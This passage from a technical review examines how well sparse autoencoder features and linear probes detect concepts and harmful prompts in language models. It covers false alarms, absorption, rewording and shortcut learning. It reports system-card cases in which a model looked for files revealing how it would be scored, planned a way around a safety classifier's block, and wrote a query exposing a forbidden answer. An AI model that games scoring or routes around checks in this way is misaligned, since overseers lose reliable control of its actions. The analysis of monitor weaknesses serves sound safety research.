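A more direct approach is to collect the texts on which a feature fires and judge how well they match its label. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 for four features in Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature for relevance, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. All the texts with strong activations matched the labels well, and those with weaker activations matched less well.

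This is good evidence that a feature can be precise at high activations, but it is an early result and doesn't show how common this is. Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, and say these features don't represent the rest. They also report that setting weak activations to zero can improve precision without making the reconstruction much worse. A user can get the same effect by raising the activation threshold.

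### Do features separate broad categories?

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with the model's own neurons, using existing categories, such as parts of speech or news topics, instead of feature labels. For each category, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one.

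For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Gemma 2 2B, this overlap was about 38% for neurons, 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 features, and even lower for one with about 65,000. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAEs reduce the mixing of concepts but do not eliminate it.

A unit can respond to two categories and still distinguish them, for example by firing weakly on one and strongly on the other. To account for this, they compare the full distributions of a unit's activations. For $k$ categories, the separability score of a unit is

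$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $f_i$ is the distribution of its activations on category $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on all categories and 1 if its activations never overlap. The table shows the averages for Gemma 2 2B.

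| Categories | Neurons | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The SAEs score higher throughout, but part of the difference comes from the scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a perfect score of 1 whenever all its activations fall in a single category. A feature that fires only once in the data automatically gets a perfect score, and one that fires twice at random among four equally common categories has a 25% chance of getting one. Ordinary neurons are active on every input, so they can't get a perfect score this way.

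In one experiment, switching off the features most active for one part of speech in the larger SAE lowered the model's accuracy by 68 percentage points on that part of speech and by the same amount, on average, on the others. A gentler method, which reduces each activation only to the extent that it is typical of the target part of speech, lowered accuracy by 58 points on the target and 28 on the others. Features most active on nouns, for example, therefore seem to matter for verbs too, although switching off many features at once could also disrupt the model in general.

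Part-of-speech categories are too broad to detect the coffin problem. "Coffee" and "coffin" are both nouns, so a feature that fires on both could get a perfect score. The score also penalises some features with a single clear meaning. For example, a feature that responds to a token's position in the sentence would fire on all four parts of speech and appear to mix them up.

### What share of all features is affected?

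None of these studies measures how many features in a whole SAE fire on text far from their labels. The 100 candidates of Ma and colleagues make up 0.6% of an SAE with 16,384 features, and their selection method favours features that follow surface cues. The four features of Templeton and colleagues are probably biased the other way. Minegishi and colleagues consider only the top feature for each word, and Fereidouni and colleagues include whole SAEs but do not use labels.

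The answer would also depend on how strongly a feature has to fire for the activation to count. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on unrelated text, so it would qualify if any activation above zero counted, but probably not if only activations above half its maximum counted, as in the counterexample search. An estimate for a whole SAE would therefore need to state its threshold, and ideally give the share of qualifying features at several thresholds.

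## What goes wrong when an active feature is taken as a sign of its concept?

Someone who wants to detect a concept with an SAE can build a feature-presence monitor in four steps:

1. Choose a feature whose label names the concept.
2. Run the text through the model and record the feature's highest activation on any token.
3. Compare that number with a threshold.
4. Raise an alarm if the number is higher.

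For a text of $n$ tokens, with $f(x_t)$ as the feature's activation at token $t$ and $\theta$ as the threshold, the rule is:

$$\text{alarm if}\quad \max_{1 \le t \le n} f(x_t) > \theta$$

One token is enough to trigger the alarm, however long the text is.

### Do developers use single features this way?

Anthropic describes a similar procedure in its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. During the later stages of training, its researchers periodically sampled transcripts of the model's work and recorded the highest activation of selected SAE features on each one. They flagged a transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. The features covered concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

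The procedure differs from the four steps above in two ways. First, Anthropic found most of the features using sets of contrasting examples for each concept, rather than relying on labels. Second, it checked the flagged transcripts before treating them as findings. A pipeline based on Claude sorted them into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, then read the most concerning of the rest.

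The filtering is necessary because a threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If 20 features flag transcripts independently, about 18% of ordinary transcripts will get at least one flag. These flags help people decide what to read, but most of them can't be signs of misconduct unless misconduct is common.

Anthropic also lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried in the alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Both cards are evidence that developers use features in audits. They don't show whether any developer lets a single feature raise alarms on user traffic, and this remains unclear because companies don't publish every detail of their safeguards.

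### How well does a label pick out a detector?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features detect the concepts in their labels. It used 500 labels at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the feature with that label had to score them higher than texts without the concept.

Wu and colleagues report the result as AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. Features chosen by label averaged 0.695. When they instead used 144 labelled examples to choose the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, the average rose to 0.917. The SAE often contained a much better detector than the one chosen by label. They attribute part of the gap to the labels, which they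 say tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Even 0.917 is barely above the 0.914 that a classifier reached on the same texts by only counting words. Vocabulary was enough to sort most of the texts, so the test can't show that the better features detect more than typical words.

Wu and colleagues describe a text's score as the highest token score in one part of the paper and as the average in another, so it's unclear whether they tested exactly the rule above. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) does use the highest activation, for ten AxBench concepts in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and reports a similar AUROC of 0.704. The AUROC falls only to 0.693 when all the texts without the concept are "hard negatives", which use an ambiguous word in a different sense. Ambiguous words therefore don't seem to be the main problem for these ten features, which did almost as badly on unrelated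 text. But each concept had only two to eight hard negatives, and these shared a word with the concept, not just a few letters, so the test could have missed features that respond to both "coffee" and "coffin".

AUROC doesn't directly measure how a monitor would perform at one threshold. We can convert roughly by assuming that the scores of texts with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.695 would then catch about 5% of the texts with the concept, and one with 0.917 would catch about 36%. Catching 90% would require an AUROC of 0.995. Feature activations are mostly zero and don't follow bell curves, so these numbers only indicate how hard it is to detect a concept at a false-positive rate of 1%.

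### Why do rare harms produce mostly false alarms?

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful prompts and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If it screens a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, it raises 90 correct alarms and misses 10 harmful prompts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so a reviewer would read about 112 flagged prompts for each harmful one.

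In general, if a share $p$ of prompts is harmful, $s$ is the sensitivity and $r$ is the false-positive rate, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,r}$$

When harm is rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add ten correct alarms and leave precision at about 1%. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-positive rate instead.

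| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Researchers often test detectors at much higher false-positive rates. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, combines several features into a detector and sets its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign prompts. That is reasonable for comparing methods on a set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but on the million prompts above, it would mean about 50,000 false alarms.

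Other detectors have the same problem. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English text it flagged 88.6% of harmful cases and 1.3% of harmless ones, close to the rates in the example. At those rates, 41% of its flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful, but only 0.7% would be correct if one in 10,000 were. The share of correct flags could be higher in real use, because Tuzhykov used synthetic messages and deliberately made most of the harmless ones similar to harmful ones.

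Wu and colleagues tested whether their comparison of methods held when the concept was rare by adding 3,600 texts without it, so that only about 1% of texts contained it. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, and the features chosen by label still did poorly. Many harms that developers worry about are far rarer than that.

False firings like the coffin one also matter more when the concept being monitored is rare. Suppose a feature fires equally often on texts about coffee and texts about coffins, and that coffee texts are 30 times as common. Its precision would be about 97% as a coffee monitor but only about 3% as a coffin monitor, because most of its alarms would come from coffee texts.

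### How does text length add false alarms?

The false-positive rate above is the share of texts that trigger a false alarm, but features fire on tokens. If a feature wrongly exceeds the threshold on a share $q$ of tokens, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a text of $n$ tokens is:

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

An error once in 100,000 tokens sounds negligible. The table shows how many harmless texts would trigger a false alarm at that rate.

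| Length of text | Share with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1% |
| 2,000 tokens | 2% |
| 20,000 tokens | 18% |
| 200,000 tokens | 86% |

A threshold that works on short prompts can fail on long documents or on the transcript of an AI agent that has worked for hours. For a false-positive rate of 1% on texts of 200,000 tokens, the feature could wrongly exceed the threshold only about once every 20 million tokens.

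Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a text that mentions a coffin once will probably mention it again. If the errors come in groups of ten, then at the same overall rate a group begins only once in a million tokens, and 0.2% of texts of 2,000 tokens trigger a false alarm instead of 2%. Fewer texts are affected, but they are the same kind of text each time, so a coffee monitor would flag an undertaker's correspondence almost every day.

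Averaging a feature's activations over a text reduces the effect of a single error, but it also hides short passages that matter. If ten tokens in a document of 2,000 are about making a bomb, and the feature fires only on those ten, at strength 10 each, the average is 0.05. A harmless message of 20 tokens has the same average if the feature fires on only one of them, at strength 1.

### When does a higher threshold help?

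Raising the activation threshold removes the false positives caused by overlapping directions, because these tend to be weak, but it doesn't remove those caused by two meanings sharing a token.

An invented feature for violent shootings shows the difference. Among a million texts, 100 describe shootings, 1,000 describe photo shoots and 10,000 are on loosely related subjects such as fireworks. The feature responds to the word "shoot", so its highest activation in a text follows the same bell curve for shootings and photo shoots, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. It also fires weakly on the loosely related texts because of overlap, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. It is zero on all other texts.

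| Threshold | Shootings flagged | Photo shoots flagged | Related texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 996 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 95 | 952 | 228 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 75 | 748 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 12 | 25 | 252 | 0 | 9.1% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 removes most of the alarms on related texts and misses only five shootings. Raising it from 8 to 12 misses another 50 shootings and doesn't improve precision, because the monitor stops flagging photo shoots at the same rate as shootings. Precision can't exceed 9.1%, the share of shootings among all texts that contain the word.

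The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude resembles the fireworks case, since its strongest activations matched its label well and its weaker ones often didn't. The exposure feature in Llama probably resembles the photo shoot case, since Ronge and colleagues describe its response to photography as strong. We can't tell which case the coffee feature in layer 29 resembles, because they don't numerically compare its activations on "coffeeshop" and "coffin".

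### Why does a feature miss its own concept?

The examples so far assume that the feature fires whenever its concept appears. One documented reason it may not is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one on some of the text where the general one should fire.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $u$ and the word "short" by a direction $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's vector for the token "short" is then $u + v$. An SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

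- **Two features fire.** One has the direction $u$ and the other $v$, each with an activation of 1. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$.
- **One feature fires.** The feature for "short" has the direction $u + v$, whose length is $\sqrt{2}$, and an activation of 1. The penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$.

Training favours solutions with fewer active features, so the feature specific to "short" also carries the information that the word starts with S. The general "starts with S" feature then stays at zero on "short", while firing normally on other words that start with S.

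Researchers study absorption with first letters because they know which letter each token begins with. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. It also reports that several features together often replace the one that fails to fire, which makes the replacements harder to find.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) compares first-letter features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. The features came from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma models. No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to learn features with high precision and low sensitivity, while those with many tended to learn the opposite. Adjusting the sparsity reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for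 Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a new SAE design for absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of related concepts.

If a weapons feature were affected in this way, it might respond to guns, knives and grenades but not to crossbows, because the SAE has a separate crossbow feature. A monitor that relied on the weapons feature could detect 95% of the texts in a mixed test set about weapons and still miss every request that was only about crossbows.

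Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed cases of any kind. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. GPT-4.1 mini didn't see the feature's label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

The main results are for an SAE with about a million features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 for accuracy, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so the label score is a poor predictor of how much a feature misses.

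The missed texts appear to have been fair tests. Human raters judged 62 of them without knowing where they came from, and found 79% indistinguishable from texts that activate the feature, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it.

But ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature that fires on 70% of similar texts has a 15% chance of firing on at most five out of ten, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than they appear. Chance is much less likely to explain the worst 23. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and features that depend on long context, which together removed about 79% of the features they sampled. The remaining features may be simpler than average. In Gemma Scope as a whole, larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

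High sensitivity in this test doesn't mean that a feature detects the concept in its label. If a feature responds to "coff", the texts that activate it contain "coff", and the new texts probably will too. The feature could score 100% while missing every text about espresso. A monitor with a threshold above zero would also miss more than these figures suggest, because Tian and colleagues counted any firing, however weak.

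### What happens when someone rewords the text?

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores, on layer 8 of GPT-2. They varied $k$ and the total number of features, and grouped the features by how often they fire.

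The share of rare features that survived rewording fell from 65% at $k = 32$ to 59% at $k = 64$ and 50% at $k = 128$. The total number of features made almost no difference. At least 95% of common features survived in the smallest and largest SAEs tested.

Features disappear more often after rewording when the SAE allows more of them to be active at once. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff that determines which features are active. When $k$ is large, many features have similar scores near the cutoff, so a small change in wording can change which ones make it. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% stopped firing after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. A larger $k$ also made the reconstruction more accurate, so someone who chooses an SAE by reconstruction error may end up with less reliable features.

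Adding a training term that rewards active features for staying above their closest competitors in the paraphrase raised the survival of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts. Many rare features were still unstable after this change.

The result matters most for monitors that count any firing, because a high threshold would already exclude many of the activations near the cutoff. It may also understate the problem for rare harms. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it fires on between 0.5% and 5% of the model's vectors, and they leave out features that fire less often. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 coffee feature fires on only 0.019% of tokens, and a feature for a rare harm could fire even less often.

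A feature that follows a particular word should stop firing when that word disappears, so a lost firing is not always an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may work this way. But a monitor that relies on such a feature can still miss a harmful request if a user rewords it without changing its meaning.

### Word, topic or intention?

Even when a feature fires reliably, an alarm can support claims of very different strength. Take a feature labelled "deception":

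- **The word occurs.** The feature fires on "lie" in "lie down on the sofa".
- **The topic is present.** It fires when the model summarises a spy novel.
- **The model intends something.** It fires when the model writes a false report to hide a mistake.

The rule at the start of the section gives the same output in all three cases, but the features that fire on "exposure" or "coff" support only the claim about words.

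A harm monitor usually has to detect more than a message's topic. Tuzhykov labels messages by the speaker's role, so a scammer's message counts as harmful but a bank's warning about the same scam does not. The commercial service flagged 95% of messages from perpetrators and none of the 133 educational texts. A feature that correctly detects fraud as a topic should fire on both kinds of text.

Anthropic had to make the same distinction. The groups of transcripts it discarded included some where the model was only reading about a concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Those flags could have been correct about the topic, but they weren't evidence of what the model was trying to do.

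Two of Anthropic's examples are more informative. In a transcript that the monitoring flagged, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model was searching for files that might show how its task would be scored. In a separate investigation of overly aggressive actions, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script, and the model then planned to let the user add it later. Features related to evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither, so a simple word match is unlikely.

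Firing of this kind still doesn't show that the model intends to do wrong. Anthropic used another tool that translates the model's internal vectors into sentences, and its output suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features track the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. Anthropic warns that the tool can make up details, so its output isn't proof either.

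In a steering experiment, Anthropic strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model was looking for login credentials. The model then searched for them less often because it more often refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model went about the task by ordinary means. Although strengthening a feature artificially isn't the same as observing it fire naturally, the experiment suggests that a feature can be strongly active when the model decides not to act, so an alarm based on the feature could be set off by a model that is being careful.

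An inactive feature can also mislead. In one episode, the model wrote an overly broad database query that revealed an answer it had been told not to look up. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident. Features associated with cheating fired after the answer appeared. The timing makes Anthropic's reading plausible, but the earlier inactivity supports it only if those features reliably fire on deliberate cheating. The results on absorption and rewording show why that needs testing.

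### How much does the coffee study tell us about monitors?

Ronge and colleagues concluded that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses. They did not test a harm monitor, deployed or experimental, so any conclusion about monitoring drawn from their examples is an inference.

The evidence strongly supports the conclusion that a feature's label isn't sufficient reason to trust a monitor that uses it. One counterexample is enough to show that a label doesn't guarantee precision, and a public set of SAEs contained several. Other studies, with different models and larger samples, support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues found that features chosen for their labels performed poorly at detection, and Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few inserted words.

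Examples like the coffee feature's response to coffins are weak evidence of how many false alarms a particular harm monitor would raise. They are hand-picked, and none involves a feature that someone had selected and tested for detecting harm. We also don't know how often the coffee feature would fire falsely in real traffic. A monitor for a rare harm could have a precision below 1% even if its feature had no such odd response. Another monitor could work well despite having one, if few harmless texts contain the token that triggers it.

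Ronge and colleagues argue that safety research should prioritize predicting and controlling what models output. They compare this to drug approval, which requires evidence of a drug's effects but not a full explanation of how it works. By the same reasoning, a feature with a wrong label can still make a good monitor if someone has measured its error rates on the kind of text it will screen.

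## Do classifiers that combine features or read raw activations avoid the error?

A monitor that relies on a single feature has no way to correct for that feature firing on the wrong text. A classifier that combines many features can weigh the false firing against other evidence. A linear probe reads the model's activations without an SAE, so it doesn't depend on the feature. Both the classifier and the probe learn from labelled examples, though, and can pick up errors from them.

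### How can other features cancel a false firing?

The classifier first reduces each feature to one number per text, often its highest activation on any token. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad z_i = \max_t f_i(x_t)$$

Here $z_i$ is the highest activation of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is an offset. The classifier flags a text when $s(x)$ passes a threshold. Researchers usually find the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them so that labelled texts with the concept score higher than those without it. They often add a penalty on the size of the weights, which can push most of them to zero.

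Suppose a coffee monitor uses three features. The first fires on words starting with "coff" and has a weight of 0.5, the second fires on hot drinks and has a weight of 1, and the third fires on burials and has a weight of −0.5. The offset is zero and the threshold is 2. The table compares this monitor with one that uses only the "coff" feature and has the same threshold.

| Text | "Coff" | Hot drinks | Burial | Score | Three features | "Coff" alone |
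|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café review | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6.5 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Espresso recipe | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Alarm | Missed |
| Report of a funeral | 5 | 0 | 6 | −0.5 | No alarm | False alarm |
| Coffee after a funeral | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Advert for a coffin-shaped bookshelf | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | False alarm | False alarm |

The burial feature cancels the false firing on the funeral report, and the drinks feature detects the espresso recipe. The bookshelf advert still produces a false positive because no other feature fires on it.

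Logistic regression will give the burial feature a negative weight only if the labelled examples include text about burials that doesn't mention coffee. If all the examples without coffee are about tax law and football, the "coff" feature separates the two groups almost perfectly, and training has little effect on the burial feature's weight.

### How does a linear probe read the raw vector?

A linear probe gives a token with vector $h$ the score $\theta \cdot h + b$, where $\theta$ is a direction learned from labelled examples. We can compare this with the feature classifier by writing $h$ as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$:

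$$\theta \cdot h = \theta \cdot b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(\theta \cdot d_i) + \theta \cdot e$$

At a single token, the probe therefore also weights the features, giving feature $i$ the weight $\theta \cdot d_i$. If $\theta$ is at right angles to the direction of the "coff" feature, that feature's firing adds nothing to the score. The probe can also use the information in $e$, which the SAE failed to reconstruct. It has less freedom in setting the feature weights, however, because they all depend on $\theta$.

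A text has many tokens, so either kind of classifier needs a way to combine them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes linear and SAE probes that first reduce all the token vectors to one, and an attention probe that learns how much each token should count:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta_v \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{\theta_q \cdot h_u}}$$

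The direction $\theta_q$ determines which tokens matter, and $\theta_v$ determines what they contribute. Reading only the last token is simpler and can work well, because attention has already carried information there from the rest of the text.

### Anthropic's study of bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well feature classifiers and linear probes separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and one they call "human". They used activations from the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs trained on extra biology text.

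The method of combining activations across tokens made a large difference. Taking each feature's highest activation over the whole prompt let the feature classifier beat the raw-activation classifier on every synthetic set. On the human set, reading only the last token worked better. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why, but they note that taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which may let it overfit the synthetic prompts.

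The most striking result was on a synthetic set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which writes text as letters, digits and symbols. The feature classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on this set, against 0.90 for raw activations. ROC-AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.96 catches about 56% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with 0.90 catches about 30%.

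As with the coffee feature that fired on Japanese text, this suggests that the feature classifier relied on more than English spelling. It doesn't show that the classifier relied on harmfulness, since other patterns in the prompts can remain after translation.

Features didn't capture everything the classifiers could use. Where classifiers that used features did worse than those that used raw activations, adding information from the SAE's reconstruction error closed the gap. Surprisingly, a classifier that used only this error did about as well as one that used features or raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty makes feature activations too small, which leaves part of each feature in the error.

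### Why did academic formatting count as harmless?

Bricken and colleagues read the prompts that activate the features with the largest weights. One feature fired on instructions for formatting academic writing. It had a large negative weight, so its activation counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. But asking for a certain heading style or length of text has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

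The feature fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, including the translated one, and most of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in its data, but we shouldn't expect that pattern to hold elsewhere. The same pattern also caused errors in the raw-activation classifier, which was trained on the same kind of data.

When Bricken and colleagues set this feature to zero and retrained the classifier, it did worse on those three synthetic sets and about the same on the human set. The drop means that part of the 0.96 on translated prompts may have come from the shortcut. It doesn't show that the feature was useful, because the three synthetic sets share the flaw.

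Unlike the coffee feature, the formatting feature apparently fired on the text its description covers, and the mistake was in the weight the classifier gave it. Combining features can cancel one feature's false firings but also introduce an error that none of the features has individually.

This error was easy to notice with features because someone could read the prompts that activated a feature with a suspicious weight. Bricken and colleagues searched the raw-activation classifier for shortcuts in a similar way and found patterns that had much less influence on its decisions. They also built decision trees from features. The trees are easier to follow because each step checks whether a feature is above a threshold, but they were less accurate than logistic regression.

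But finding a shortcut doesn't remove it from the data, and a retrained classifier may use other features that follow the same pattern. Adding harmful prompts that contain formatting instructions would fix this more reliably because it would break the pattern for both kinds of classifier.

### Google DeepMind's comparison on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier that uses few features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than a linear probe, which can more easily learn accidental patterns.

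The comparison used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources as the unfamiliar set. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it. The unfamiliar set used different jailbreaks and different innocuous tasks. Because harmful words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, the comparison is a much better test of intention than most.

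The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts like those in training, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

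Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt vectors. On familiar test prompts, it scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original vectors, but on unfamiliar ones it scored 0.048 lower. If these scores are AUROCs, as elsewhere in the study, then under the same bell-curve assumption a drop from 0.999 to 0.951 would reduce the share of harmful prompts a monitor catches at a 1% false-positive rate from about 98% to about half. The gap on unfamiliar prompts suggests that the SAE discards information about harmful intent, which reweighting its features cannot restore.

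Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons why features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the concepts needed. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case using only a few features would not stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts.

An early version of Smith and colleagues' data had such a shortcut. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless source contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's success, as they acknowledge, since a probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned the same shortcuts. They add that other researchers found similar flaws by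 reading the texts that most activate a linear probe, so an SAE isn't the only way to find them.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts on unfamiliar datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the coffee features. It similarly reports that SAE features are also vulnerable to shortcuts in the training data.

Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority because of this and other studies, but kept using SAEs to explore data. They recommended linear probes for monitoring unsafe behaviour with little compute.

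### Why do some studies favour features?

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that classifiers using features often beat probes on the model's raw activations at tasks such as detecting toxic messages and jailbreaks. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and applied logistic regression.

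Their probe on the model's vectors read only the last token, while the feature classifier used the whole text. The feature classifier's advantage may therefore come partly from reading more tokens. A fairer comparison would combine tokens in the same way for both.

Replacing totals with ones and zeros also discards useful information if a feature's false firings are weaker than its correct ones. A feature that fires at strength 2 on "coffin" and 10 on "coffee" gets the same value for both, so the classifier has to use other features to tell them apart.

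Features look more useful when nobody has examples of the harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector that learns only from safe text. It works in four steps:

1. Group safe examples by their SAE features.
2. Keep only the features that fire most often across all the safe examples.
3. Find the group whose centre is closest to the new text.
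4. Raise an alarm if the text's activations on the kept features are too far from that centre.

The detector doesn't use labels, and no single feature determines its result. When Chen and colleagues applied an existing clustering method to SAE features instead of raw vectors, its average AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in the five larger models they tested. Their own detector reached 0.90. A common statistical method reached 0.89 on raw vectors, so features helped some methods much more than others.

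A linear probe still outperformed the detector in all six models. With 5% of safe text flagged, the probe caught 88% to 96% of unsafe cases, and the detector caught 26% to 68%. Only the probe was trained on unsafe examples, so the gap doesn't show that raw vectors are better than features.

### How often do recent detectors flag harmless text?

F1, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity, doesn't give a monitor's false-positive rate, and neither does AUROC. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports an average F1 of 89.3 out of 100 for a detector that follows how a prompt's vector changes from layer to layer, but we can't infer from that score how many harmless prompts the detector would flag elsewhere.

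AI companies have a practical reason to measure false alarms directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes whose scores can trigger a protective measure when they pass a threshold, and its error measure gives the most weight to false alarms. Two other detectors come from companies:

- **Anthropic's probe.** *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 as a defence against jailbreaks. It was almost as hard to get past as a separate classifier made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.
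- **SingProbe.** Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small network that reads three of a model's layers while the model writes its answer. Its training data includes pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, to discourage it from relying on words.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests on four families of models. The table compares the false-positive rates of these detectors with that of the detector that learns only from safe text.

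| Detector | Harmless text | Share flagged | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on four model families | Prompts that merely sound harmful | 29–42% | *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* |
| SAE detector trained on safe text | Includes two kinds of text missing from its training data | 12–92%, or at most 4.1% after adjustment | Chen and colleagues |
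| Probe on Claude Sonnet 4 | Real chatbot conversations | 0.1%, set by choice of threshold | Anthropic, its developer |
| SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash | Mathematics, programming, school science and general tasks | 0.08% of prompts, 0.01% of responses | Ant Group, its developer |

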